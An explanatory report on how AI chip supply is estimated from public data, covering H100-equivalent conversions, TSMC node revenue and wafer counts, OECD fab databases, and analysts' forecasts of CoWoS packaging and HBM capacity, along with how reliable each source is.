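# Public data on the supply of AI computing power: sources, reliability and limits

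## What is being counted, from silicon wafer to running model

AI compute supply is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of these chips; Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Nobody publishes how many of these chips exist, where they run or who uses them, so researchers infer this from company accounts, analysts' reports, satellite images, permits and customs records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps open datasets on chips and data centres, does much of this work. Where it can, it gives 90% intervals for its estimates, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower.

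AI computing power is hard to count partly because a chip passes through many companies before it is used. A finished chip can sit in a warehouse for months, and the company that eventually buys it may never run its own models on it.

### The supply chain

An AI chip starts as a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across that carries the circuits for the arithmetic. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the wafers for the leading American chips to its customers' designs. Cutting up a wafer gives a few dozen usable processor dies. AI dies are large, which makes defects more likely. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%.

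The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins dies and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, the parts lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows.

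This process produces a finished chip, but "chip" can mean either a single die or a package that holds several. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of AI chip) of its Blackwell generation outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two. Epoch AI notes that the number was 3 million in packages, the unit everyone else uses.

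Chips go into servers, commonly eight to a machine for the older H100 or 72 to a rack for Blackwell, and servers go into data centers. Each layer adds to the power needed per chip. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a set of reference tables, lists the H100's maximum draw as 700 watts. A standard H100 server needs 1,275 watts per GPU, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and other IT equipment brings that to roughly 1,450. Cooling and electrical losses add more, which is measured by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of a facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. At a peak PUE between 1.1 and 1.7, the range in the same documentation, the site needs about 1,600 to 2,500 watts per 700-watt chip.

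The AI developer, at the end of the chain, may own none of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get a share of their parent companies' chips, and the parents use the rest for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the examples of serving cloud customers and running the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

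### H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of different power gives a fairly useless total. The usual fix is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is

H100e = N × P ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

where N is the number of chips and P is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that one of them can perform per second. The constant is the H100's own peak, which follows from its design. *peak FLOPS*, a technical note, multiplies 528 matrix units by 1,024 operations per clock tick and 1.83 billion ticks per second. That gives 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the rate doubles on 8-bit numbers.

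Amazon's Trainium2 chip has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, which is 0.656 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 therefore come to about 920,000 H100e. By the same calculation, a Google TPU v7 counts as roughly 2.3 H100e, and Epoch AI counts Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.32.

The definition specifies "dense" because Nvidia also quotes a figure for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips certain multiplications by zero. The sparse figure is twice as high, so dividing one chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense figure mistakenly doubles that chip's weight.

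These comparisons use specifications on paper and leave out a lot. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory (141 gigabytes against 80, and 4.8 terabytes per second against about 3.35), but its 8-bit peak is the same, so each H200 counts as exactly one H100e. That is acceptable for training, which is usually limited by the rate of arithmetic, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for that use. Inference (running a finished model for its users) depends much more on memory and on the links between chips.

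In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that takes both into account. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. That is a large gap, given that people often use 8-bit compute as a stand-in for everything AI chips do. H100e also doesn't account for utilisation, so a chip that idles half the day or waits on a slow network counts in full.

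### Five quantities that go by one name

*Capacity* is the rate at which a factory could produce something at a given moment, usually in wafers per month. Industry analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, the total for 2025 would be about 645,000 wafers. Multiplying the later midpoint by twelve gives about 840,000, which is 30% too high because it ignores the growth during the year. Neither total accounts for faulty packages.

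*Production* is the number of working chips made, including unsold ones. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, and the company wrote down inventory that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 units. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of that year. Making these chips used wafers, memory and packaging, but a count of sales to that date would exclude them.

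*Sales* are the chips that designers have sold or delivered. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It does not subtract retired chips, which it expects to matter little while the stock grows this fast.

*Installed stock* means chips running in a data center. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any data center has them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start operating one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters.

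*Use* is the part of the installed stock available to a particular developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and the five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The uncertainty is considerable, with the estimate for DeepMind alone ranging from 1 to 2.5 million. Use in this sense doesn't measure how busy a developer keeps its chips.

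So 20 million, 12 to 16 million, and 6 million are all defensible totals for the same day. Figures by country can also mislead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China had 15%, but many of those machines are used over the internet, so their users may be in other countries.

### The scarcest input

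A dependency model links each stage of supply to the stages that it needs. Its central rule is that the scarcest input sets the output:

chips = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per chip)

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one quarter's supplies for an imaginary chip with two dies and eight memory stacks.

| Input | Supply in the quarter | Needed per chip | Chips this allows |
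|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers with 40 good dies each | 2 dies | 200,000 |
| HBM | 1,200,000 stacks | 8 stacks | 150,000 |
| Packaging | 12,000 wafers with room for 15 packages each | 1 package | 180,000 |

Memory is the scarcest input, so it limits output to 150,000 chips and leaves 100,000 good dies unused. A new packaging line would not increase output. Another 400,000 memory stacks would, but only to 180,000 chips, where packaging becomes the limit. If one package in ten fails, the dies and memory inside it are scrapped, and without the extra memory, output falls from 150,000 to 135,000 working chips.

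The same rule applies downstream. Suppose each of these chips needs 2 kilowatts at the site and new data centers have 200 megawatts connected. Then 100,000 chips can run, and 35,000 remain uninstalled. An estimate based on memory-chip supply would be 135,000, and one based on electricity would be 100,000. Both would be right, the first for production and the second for additions to the installed stock.

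In real supply chains, the amount of an input available for AI isn't fixed, because buyers can bid it away from other uses. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use advanced logic wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American AI chip designers took only about a tenth of the world's supply in 2025, so they could get more by paying more. They couldn't do the same for packaging in the winter of 2024–25, when they were already taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. By the second half of 2025, the packaging shortage had eased and they were taking nearly all the HBM instead, so a model that treated packaging as the permanent limit would have been wrong within a year.

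Timing is also a problem, because a chip's inputs are produced weeks before the chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks between the completion of a logic wafer and the shipment of the finished chip in one analysis, and roughly 16 in another. Because the industry is growing quickly, this difference can move a large block of production from one quarter into another. The full model with real numbers therefore needs a lag for every stage.

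### Who needs the estimates

Forecasters of AI progress are the most obvious users of this data, because more computing power has been one of the main sources of better models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, uses supply-chain bottlenecks to project a world total of 100 million H100e in December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. Its growth rate of 2.25 times a year implies a total of around 18 million at the end of 2025, which looks slightly low compared with the 20 million sold but too high compared with the 12 to 16 million running.

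Estimates of when AI developers' growth in compute must slow also depend on these totals. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total, so an error in the starting share would shift the predicted date of the slowdown.

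Export-control officials need to know what China can make for itself to judge how much a licence or a ban would change. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates about 800,000, or some 530,000 H100e, and suggests that the official figure might cover only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. The difference matters a good deal for assessing Huawei, but less for deciding whether to license the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory, which Nvidia probably meant for Chinese customers. Selling them would release more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year, even on the higher estimate.

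Grid planners need to know how much power will be drawn and when. The chips in Epoch AI's first published count, a little over 15 million H100e, would draw more than 10 gigawatts by themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be more than 20 gigawatts. But chips draw no power while they sit in a warehouse. A planner who uses sales figures to decide on power stations and transmission lines risks building for load that arrives late or in another region.

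### Three tests for a source

A disclosed figure may measure one quantity more directly than another. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which is close to a direct measure of power but a rather indirect measure of chips. To convert the power into chips, Epoch AI has to judge whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power of whole facilities (it assigns a 90% probability to IT power), guess which Nvidia chips OpenAI was renting, and divide by the watts that each type needs. It estimates 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

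Sources also differ in whether anyone is liable for the number. Nvidia reports its revenue in filings to the US securities regulator, and a false figure there can bring penalties and lawsuits. An analyst who misjudges TSMC's packaging capacity mainly risks embarrassment. Nvidia is liable only for the revenue it reports, not for the number of chips an outsider calculates from it. The source's motive matters too. The best power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors, so Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts.

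The last test is whether anyone has checked the method against a true value. Such a check usually relies on an anchor disclosure, a figure that a company itself states. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales did reasonably well, with a Blackwell estimate about 15% below Huang's figure once both counted dies the same way.

Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was too high. You et al. put 1.3 million chips at two large Amazon campuses, judged that these were about half of the total, and settled on 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million in March 2026. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley had used packaging allocations to predict that 1.1 to 1.4 million would be made that year, a forecast which You et al. had considered but thought too low. Epoch AI's revised quarterly figures for 2025 add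 up to just under 1.1 million.

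## Wafer output: foundry revenue and factory databases

TSMC makes the logic wafers for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips. Each quarter it reports the share of its wafer revenue that came from each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. In node names such as "3 nm" and "5 nm", a smaller number means a newer and denser process. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 28% of its wafer revenue from 3 nm and 35% from 5 nm. It shipped the equivalent of 3.96 million 12-inch (300 mm) wafers across all nodes.

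TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it makes at each node, the price of a wafer or how many each customer bought. Its other revenue breakdowns, by type of product and by region, don't separate out AI chips. High-performance computing brought in 55% of revenue that quarter, but this category also includes processors for ordinary servers and PCs. North American customers accounted for 74%, which includes Apple's phone chips as well as Nvidia's chips.

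TSMC occasionally gives a figure for AI alone. At a symposium in May 2026, it projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Readers can't convert this into a number of wafers without a count for 2022 or 2026.

### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI estimates wafer counts in its model of chip components with two divisions:

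TSMC wafers = node revenue ÷ average price per wafer

world wafers = TSMC wafers ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity

TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion. At Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 per wafer, that comes to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced capacity, the world total is about 445,000.

The node percentages apply to wafer revenue, which is only about 85% of TSMC's total revenue because the company also sells packaging and other services. Taking 28% of the $33.73 billion total gives $9.4 billion and 472,000 wafers, which is 18% too high. This mistake is easy to make when working from press reports. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, for instance, describes the node figures as shares of total sales.

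The price is a bigger problem because TSMC negotiates it privately with each customer. Epoch AI puts the average price of a 3 nm wafer between $17,000 and $22,000. It also uses a range of 85% to 95% for TSMC's share of world capacity, partly because the usual estimate of 90% may include the older 7 nm node. The table shows how the fourth-quarter result changes across both ranges.

| Price per 3 nm wafer | TSMC wafers | World total, TSMC share 95% | World total, TSMC share 90% | World total, TSMC share 85% |
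|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 471,000 | 496,000 | 524,000 | 554,000 |
| $20,000 | 400,000 | 422,000 | 445,000 | 471,000 |
| $22,000 | 364,000 | 383,000 | 405,000 | 428,000 |

The highest world total is 45% above the lowest. Most of that gap comes from price, which changes the count by 29% across its range, while TSMC's share changes it by 12%. The share also matters less for AI chips, because TSMC makes the main dies for all four designers. Dividing by TSMC's share only affects how large their purchases are relative to the world's supply.

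TSMC's 5 nm revenue line is at least as important for AI as its 3 nm line. It includes the 4 nm variants used to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300 series, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains. Counting only 3 nm wafers would miss most of what Nvidia made in 2025. Epoch AI divides the 5 nm line's fourth-quarter revenue of $10.08 billion by a median price of $17,500 per wafer, which gives 576,000 wafers. If the whole line sold at $18,500, Epoch AI's estimate of the average 4 nm wafer price, the count would fall to 545,000.

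TSMC's published total of 3.96 million wafers is a weak check on these estimates. At the median prices, 3 nm and 5 nm together made up about a quarter of the wafers and 63% of the wafer revenue, so the remaining wafers must have sold for about $3,600 each on average. That average becomes about $3,700 at the lowest prices for both nodes and about $3,500 at the highest. Nobody outside TSMC knows the average price of its older wafers well enough to choose among these figures.

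### A second estimate

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also estimates TSMC's 3 nm shipments. Epoch AI compared those estimates with its own results for each quarter of 2025. The last column below shows the average price at which TSMC's revenue would match SemiAnalysis's count.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Epoch AI higher by | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
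|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suspects that its fixed price introduces error. It assumes $20,000 per wafer in every quarter, but TSMC's actual average price varies with the mix of customers and 3 nm variants. In a quarter when the actual average was higher, the method would overestimate the number of wafers.

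This probably explains why the gap varies from quarter to quarter, but I don't think it can be the whole story.

Epoch AI's wafer counts, which assume a price of $20,000 per wafer, are higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters. If that price were right on average, the counts would be too high in some quarters and too low in others. SemiAnalysis's figures imply an average price of about $21,600 for the year, and in two quarters the implied price is above the top of Epoch AI's range. So either $20,000 is too low or SemiAnalysis counted too few wafers. Epoch AI uses a lower price, about $19,000 for a 3 nm wafer, when it estimates designers' spending on logic in the same model. That price would raise the fourth-quarter count to 422,000 and widen the gap with SemiAnalysis from 4% to 10%.

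The two figures still agree fairly well, considering that TSMC keeps the actual number private. But SemiAnalysis's count is also an estimate, so the comparison can't show how far either figure is from the actual number.

### Newer figures

TSMC's accounts give exact revenue by node in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), which avoids the rounding in the percentages. According to TSMC's *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), 3 nm revenue was NT$320.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from NT$187.3 billion a year earlier. Total revenue was NT$1,270.4 billion, which TrendForce (2026) reported as $40.20 billion, implying an average exchange rate of about NT$31.6 to the dollar. At that rate, 3 nm revenue was $10.1 billion, equivalent to about 507,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The same method reproduces Epoch AI's figure of $6.03 billion for the second quarter of 2025.

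In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose to $46.72 billion. The 3 nm node supplied 33% of wafer revenue, 5 nm supplied 28% and the new 2 nm node 8%, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). If wafers again made up about 85% of total revenue, 3 nm earned roughly $13 billion, equivalent to 650,000 wafers at $20,000 each.

That would be over 60% more than three quarters earlier, though higher prices may account for some of the increase. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reported that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the quarter. This was only 10% more than a year before, while revenue in US dollars grew 41%, so revenue per wafer rose from about $8,100 to $10,400. Much of that rise must come from the shift to newer, more expensive nodes, but the published figures don't separate this from price increases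 on the same node. If the average 3 nm wafer now costs $22,000, the estimate drops from 650,000 to about 590,000.

Currency can also make growth figures misleading. The Tribune reports that TSMC's revenue grew 50.9%, which is correct in New Taiwan dollars. But nearly all of TSMC's sales are in US dollars, so the 41% growth in that currency is the relevant figure for counting wafers.

TSMC's mix of nodes is also changing. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC plans to convert 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, and 2 nm's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% in one quarter. Epoch AI's model covers only 3 nm to 5 nm, so it will need an entry for 2 nm, with another guessed price, once AI chips move to that node.

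### Factory databases

The other way to estimate wafer output is to list the factories, known as fabs, and add up what each could make. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has done this in its Semiconductor Production Database. The OECD's *The chip landscape* describes 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines.

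The OECD gets most of its data from two commercial suppliers, the chip industry's trade association SEMI and the research company TechInsights, and supplements it with its own desk research. Its SEMI data dates from the third quarter of 2025, but its TechInsights data dates from September 2024 and, for one database, summer 2023. Such delays matter more for advanced chips than for most others. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's quarterly 3 nm output grew from 72,000 wafers to 400,000 between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025.

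The database measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers that a fab can process in a month. It converts these to 8-inch equivalents, although advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that can process 100,000 12-inch wafers a month appears as 225,000. TSMC's 2025 shipments of about 15 million 12-inch wafers average 1.25 million a month in TSMC's unit and 2.8 million in the OECD's. The capacity figures also do not reflect chip type, die size or the share of dies that work, and they count a half-idle fab at its full capacity.

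The OECD gives no confidence intervals and argues that they would not be meaningful. Intervals describe measurement error, but many entries in the commercial databases are imputed values or informed guesses that the suppliers used to fill gaps. The OECD calls these "industry-informed assumptions rather than direct observations". The lack of intervals therefore doesn't mean that the figures are precise. Epoch AI's price range is also a judgement, but it concerns one visible assumption that a reader can change, whereas the judgements in a factory database are spread over more than a thousand entries.

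The OECD thinks the database probably underestimates Chinese capacity, because fabs in China disclose little and their data arrives late. The OECD finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together have nearly 90% of the world's capacity. If the Chinese figure is too low, the shares of the other four are too high.

Adding up the capacity of all fabs also makes production look more flexible than it is. A fab designed for analogue or power chips can't make logic or memory, and processes at the same node are not always interchangeable. Estimating capacity for AI chips would require identifying the fabs with the right process, but the OECD finds the commercial data on processes inconsistent and incomplete. The OECD publishes only totals by economy, partly because its contracts with the data suppliers forbid revealing data on individual firms.

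The database leaves out packaging, although the OECD hopes to add it. Even a perfect list of wafer fabs would therefore not have shown the packaging shortage of 2024–25.

### Which source can feed a model

A model of AI chips should use TSMC's revenue to estimate past production. The revenue reflects wafers that TSMC shipped, is broken down by node and is published every quarter. The main weakness is an uncertain price per wafer, but anyone can rerun the calculation with a better one. The factory databases list capacity rather than output, their errors are unknown, and they have too little detail on advanced nodes.

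Revenue still gives only the total for all customers, including phone makers. Epoch AI finds the AI portion from the other direction, starting with its estimates of how many chips each designer produced:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds enough dies for 30 chips, 70% of the dies work, and packaging succeeds 95% of the time. Each wafer then yields about 20 finished chips, so 100,000 chips require about 5,000 wafers.

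Epoch AI then has to match each quarter's chips to the quarters in which TSMC shipped their wafers, because that is when TSMC earns its revenue. With a 10-week lag and 13 weeks in a quarter, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the wafers for one quarter's chips to the quarter before and 3/13 to the same quarter.

For now, an error in the wafer price has little effect on such a model. A price 10% higher would raise AI chips' estimated share of advanced logic wafers in 2025 from about 10% to about 11%, and logic would still be far from the scarcest input. The error would matter much more if AI chips came to use most of the supply.

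The factory databases are more useful than foundry revenue for forecasting, because revenue figures end at the last quarter. The OECD counts 107 fabs at the planning or construction stage, which a forecaster can use as a starting point. But some of the planned fabs may not start construction for five years or more, and the OECD warns that companies may delay, shrink or cancel them. The forecaster would also have to find out which fabs will make advanced logic.

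## Packaging and memory: analysts' estimates and suppliers' statements

CoWoS packaging and HBM have limited AI chip production more than logic wafers have. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American chip designers together took close to 90% of both in 2025. Both are harder to count than logic wafers, because TSMC publishes its revenue for each process node but not for CoWoS, and the three HBM makers don't consistently report HBM separately from their much larger business in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the working memory of phones and computers).

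Outsiders estimate packaging in wafers per month, mostly from what TSMC's customers and equipment suppliers tell analysts and Taiwanese reporters. They estimate HBM in dollars, from company accounts and market-share surveys.

### What TSMC discloses about CoWoS

TSMC gives growth rates for its CoWoS capacity without a starting figure. In May 2024, it planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). Two years later, TrendForce reported a rate of more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over those five years. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from 180,000 to 227,000 wafers per month, which implies a 2022 capacity of roughly 9,500 to 12,000. Both ends of that range are plausible, so the growth rate doesn't show which forecast is better.

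Comparing estimates can still expose a bad mistake. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) put the growth in advanced packaging capacity at about 80% for the whole period from 2022 to 2027. Analysts think CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 alone, so someone in the chain of reporting seems to have dropped the words "per year".

TSMC's executives also comment on how scarce CoWoS is. In July 2026 the chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was responding to competition from Intel's packaging technology, so he had some reason to stress demand for TSMC's own. Modellers also can't convert the remark into a quantity.

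### A straight line between year-ends

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses analysts' figures for capacity at the end of each year: 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, is a source for all three. Epoch AI estimates each month's capacity by drawing a straight line between the year-end figures, then adds up the months in each quarter.

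TSMC opens packaging plants one at a time, so its capacity probably grows in steps. As before, a straight line between the midpoints gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. The total would be 548,000 if all the growth had come in the second half of the year, and 743,000 if it had all come in the first half. Both totals differ from the straight-line estimate by 15%, although the year-end figures are the same.

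The assumption matters more for single quarters. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. At the midpoints, both percentages come to about 124,000 wafers, so the apparent easing of the shortage comes entirely from the assumed straight-line growth in supply.

The shortage probably did ease for some chips. Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stocks built up in mid-2025 for CoWoS-S, the more mature version of the process, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, remained in short supply. But the date of the easing is less certain than the quarterly percentages suggest. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

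The price of a packaging wafer is just as uncertain. Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, while TrendForce cites an average of about $10,000 from Taiwan's Commercial Times. According to the same TrendForce item, advanced packaging makes up about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, which would be $3.4 billion in the fourth quarter if the share held. The straight-line estimate of capacity for that quarter is 198,000 CoWoS wafers. With every line full, those wafers would bring in only $2 billion at $10,000 each, but the whole $3.4 billion at $17,000. The lower price could still be right, because TSMC also sells other kinds of advanced packaging.

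### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Most forecasts of CoWoS capacity reach English-language readers second or third hand. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) and *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) are news items, which its editors produce independently of its research team. They relay reports from two Taiwanese newspapers, which credit unnamed institutional investors. TechPowerUp attributes its report to MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site with unnamed supply-chain sources, and TechSpot appears to repeat the same report. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) takes its figures from TechNews, another Taiwanese outlet. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* quotes TrendForce, which was quoting industry estimates.

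Other forecasts have a shorter chain of sources. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES makes its own forecasts, although its article *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, by Chen and Shen, relied on industry sources. Zeng (2026) is an analyst at the market research company IDC. iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* summarises a report in which Morgan Stanley drew on its own industry survey. JPMorgan also published a forecast.

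| Date of forecast | Wafers per month, 2026 | Where it appeared | Earliest source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | Chen and Shen | Industry sources |
| Late 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | TechSpot | Apparently MoneyDJ, citing supply-chain sources |
| December 2024 | 90,000 | TrendForce | Commercial Times, citing institutional investors |
| June 2025 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES | DIGITIMES |
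| September 2025 | 95,000 | JPMorgan | JPMorgan |
| Late 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | iTiger | Morgan Stanley |
| March 2026 | 125,000 | Zeng | IDC, which describes it as TSMC's target |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce | Economic Daily News, citing institutional investors |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | TechNews |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware | Industry estimates cited by TrendForce |

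The forecasts did not converge as the date approached. The highest, made in late 2024, looked like an outlier compared with the next three. But if capacity does reach 130,000, that forecast's midpoint will have been about 12% too high, while the forecasts of 88,000 to 95,000 will have been 27% to 32% too low.

Poor information explains only part of this. TSMC's plans also changed, so an analyst who knew them perfectly in June 2025 could still have been wrong about the end of 2026. DIGITIMES expected slow growth in 2026 because it thought Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs would slow. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 after Jensen Huang went to Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and TSMC decided to make more 3 nm wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, a TSMC executive said that by July 2026 the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment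 as it had first estimated.

Equipment orders may also explain why the forecasts have moved less since late 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Machines TSMC ordered after spring 2026 would therefore probably arrive too late to affect capacity at the end of 2026.

Forecasts for 2027 still differ widely. In mid-2026, a Taiwanese broker raised its end-2027 forecast from 170,000 to 180,000, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. Chen relayed "market chatter" of at least 200,000, and Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000. For the end of 2028, the broker expects 220,000, while AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000.

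### Averages, totals and year-ends

Tom's Hardware doesn't make clear whether the newest figure for 2026, just over 106,000 wafers per month, is the year's average or the level at year-end. The average is more likely, because a year-end figure of 106,000 would be a sharp downward revision, lower than every other forecast since late 2025. An average of 106,000 would come to 1.27 million wafers for the year, close to the 1.3 million that TrendForce relayed from institutional investors in April. If capacity rose in a straight line from 70,000 at the end of 2025, that average would put it at about 142,000 at the end of 2026, slightly above the June range.

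Annual totals can cause a similar confusion. DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast of 1.313 million wafers for 2026 does not confirm the 1.3 million figure from April 2026, because it covered the whole world and included "CoWoS-like" packaging, while the later figure was for TSMC alone. If TSMC's monthly figure rises steadily to the 88,000 wafers that DIGITIMES forecast for year-end, its total for 2026 would be only about 950,000.

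Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month. Its published estimates stop at the end of 2025, so this figure has not distorted them, but anyone who extends the series should replace it. Raising the year-end figure from 100,000 to 130,000 wafers per month increases the 2026 total from 1.02 million wafers to 1.2 million, or 18%.

Analysts did better on 2025. In the second half of 2024, they or their sources forecast 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000 wafers per month, and later estimates for the end of 2025 were 65,000 to 75,000. The forecasts were fairly close, but the later estimates come from largely the same group of analysts and suppliers, and TSMC has not confirmed them with a figure of its own. Epoch AI's comparisons with outside analysts have the same weakness. Its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 was 187,000 wafers, close to JPMorgan's 192,000, but some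 of its other comparisons are with SemiWiki, which also supplied the year-end capacities.

### Packaging outside TSMC

The June 2026 forecast added 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month of new capacity at outside packaging companies, which brought the industry's total close to 200,000. Mistaking that total for TSMC's own capacity would overstate TSMC's capacity by about half.

Adding the two together is risky for an estimate of AI chips even when the label is right. The largest of the outside companies, Taiwan's ASE, plans to have its own advanced packaging capacity of 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2027, up from an earlier plan of 30,000, according to UDN. Its three main projects are central processors for Nvidia and AMD and network switch chips for Broadcom. AI servers need these parts, but none of them is an AI chip. The capacity may help the supply of AI chips indirectly by taking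 work that would otherwise compete for TSMC's lines.

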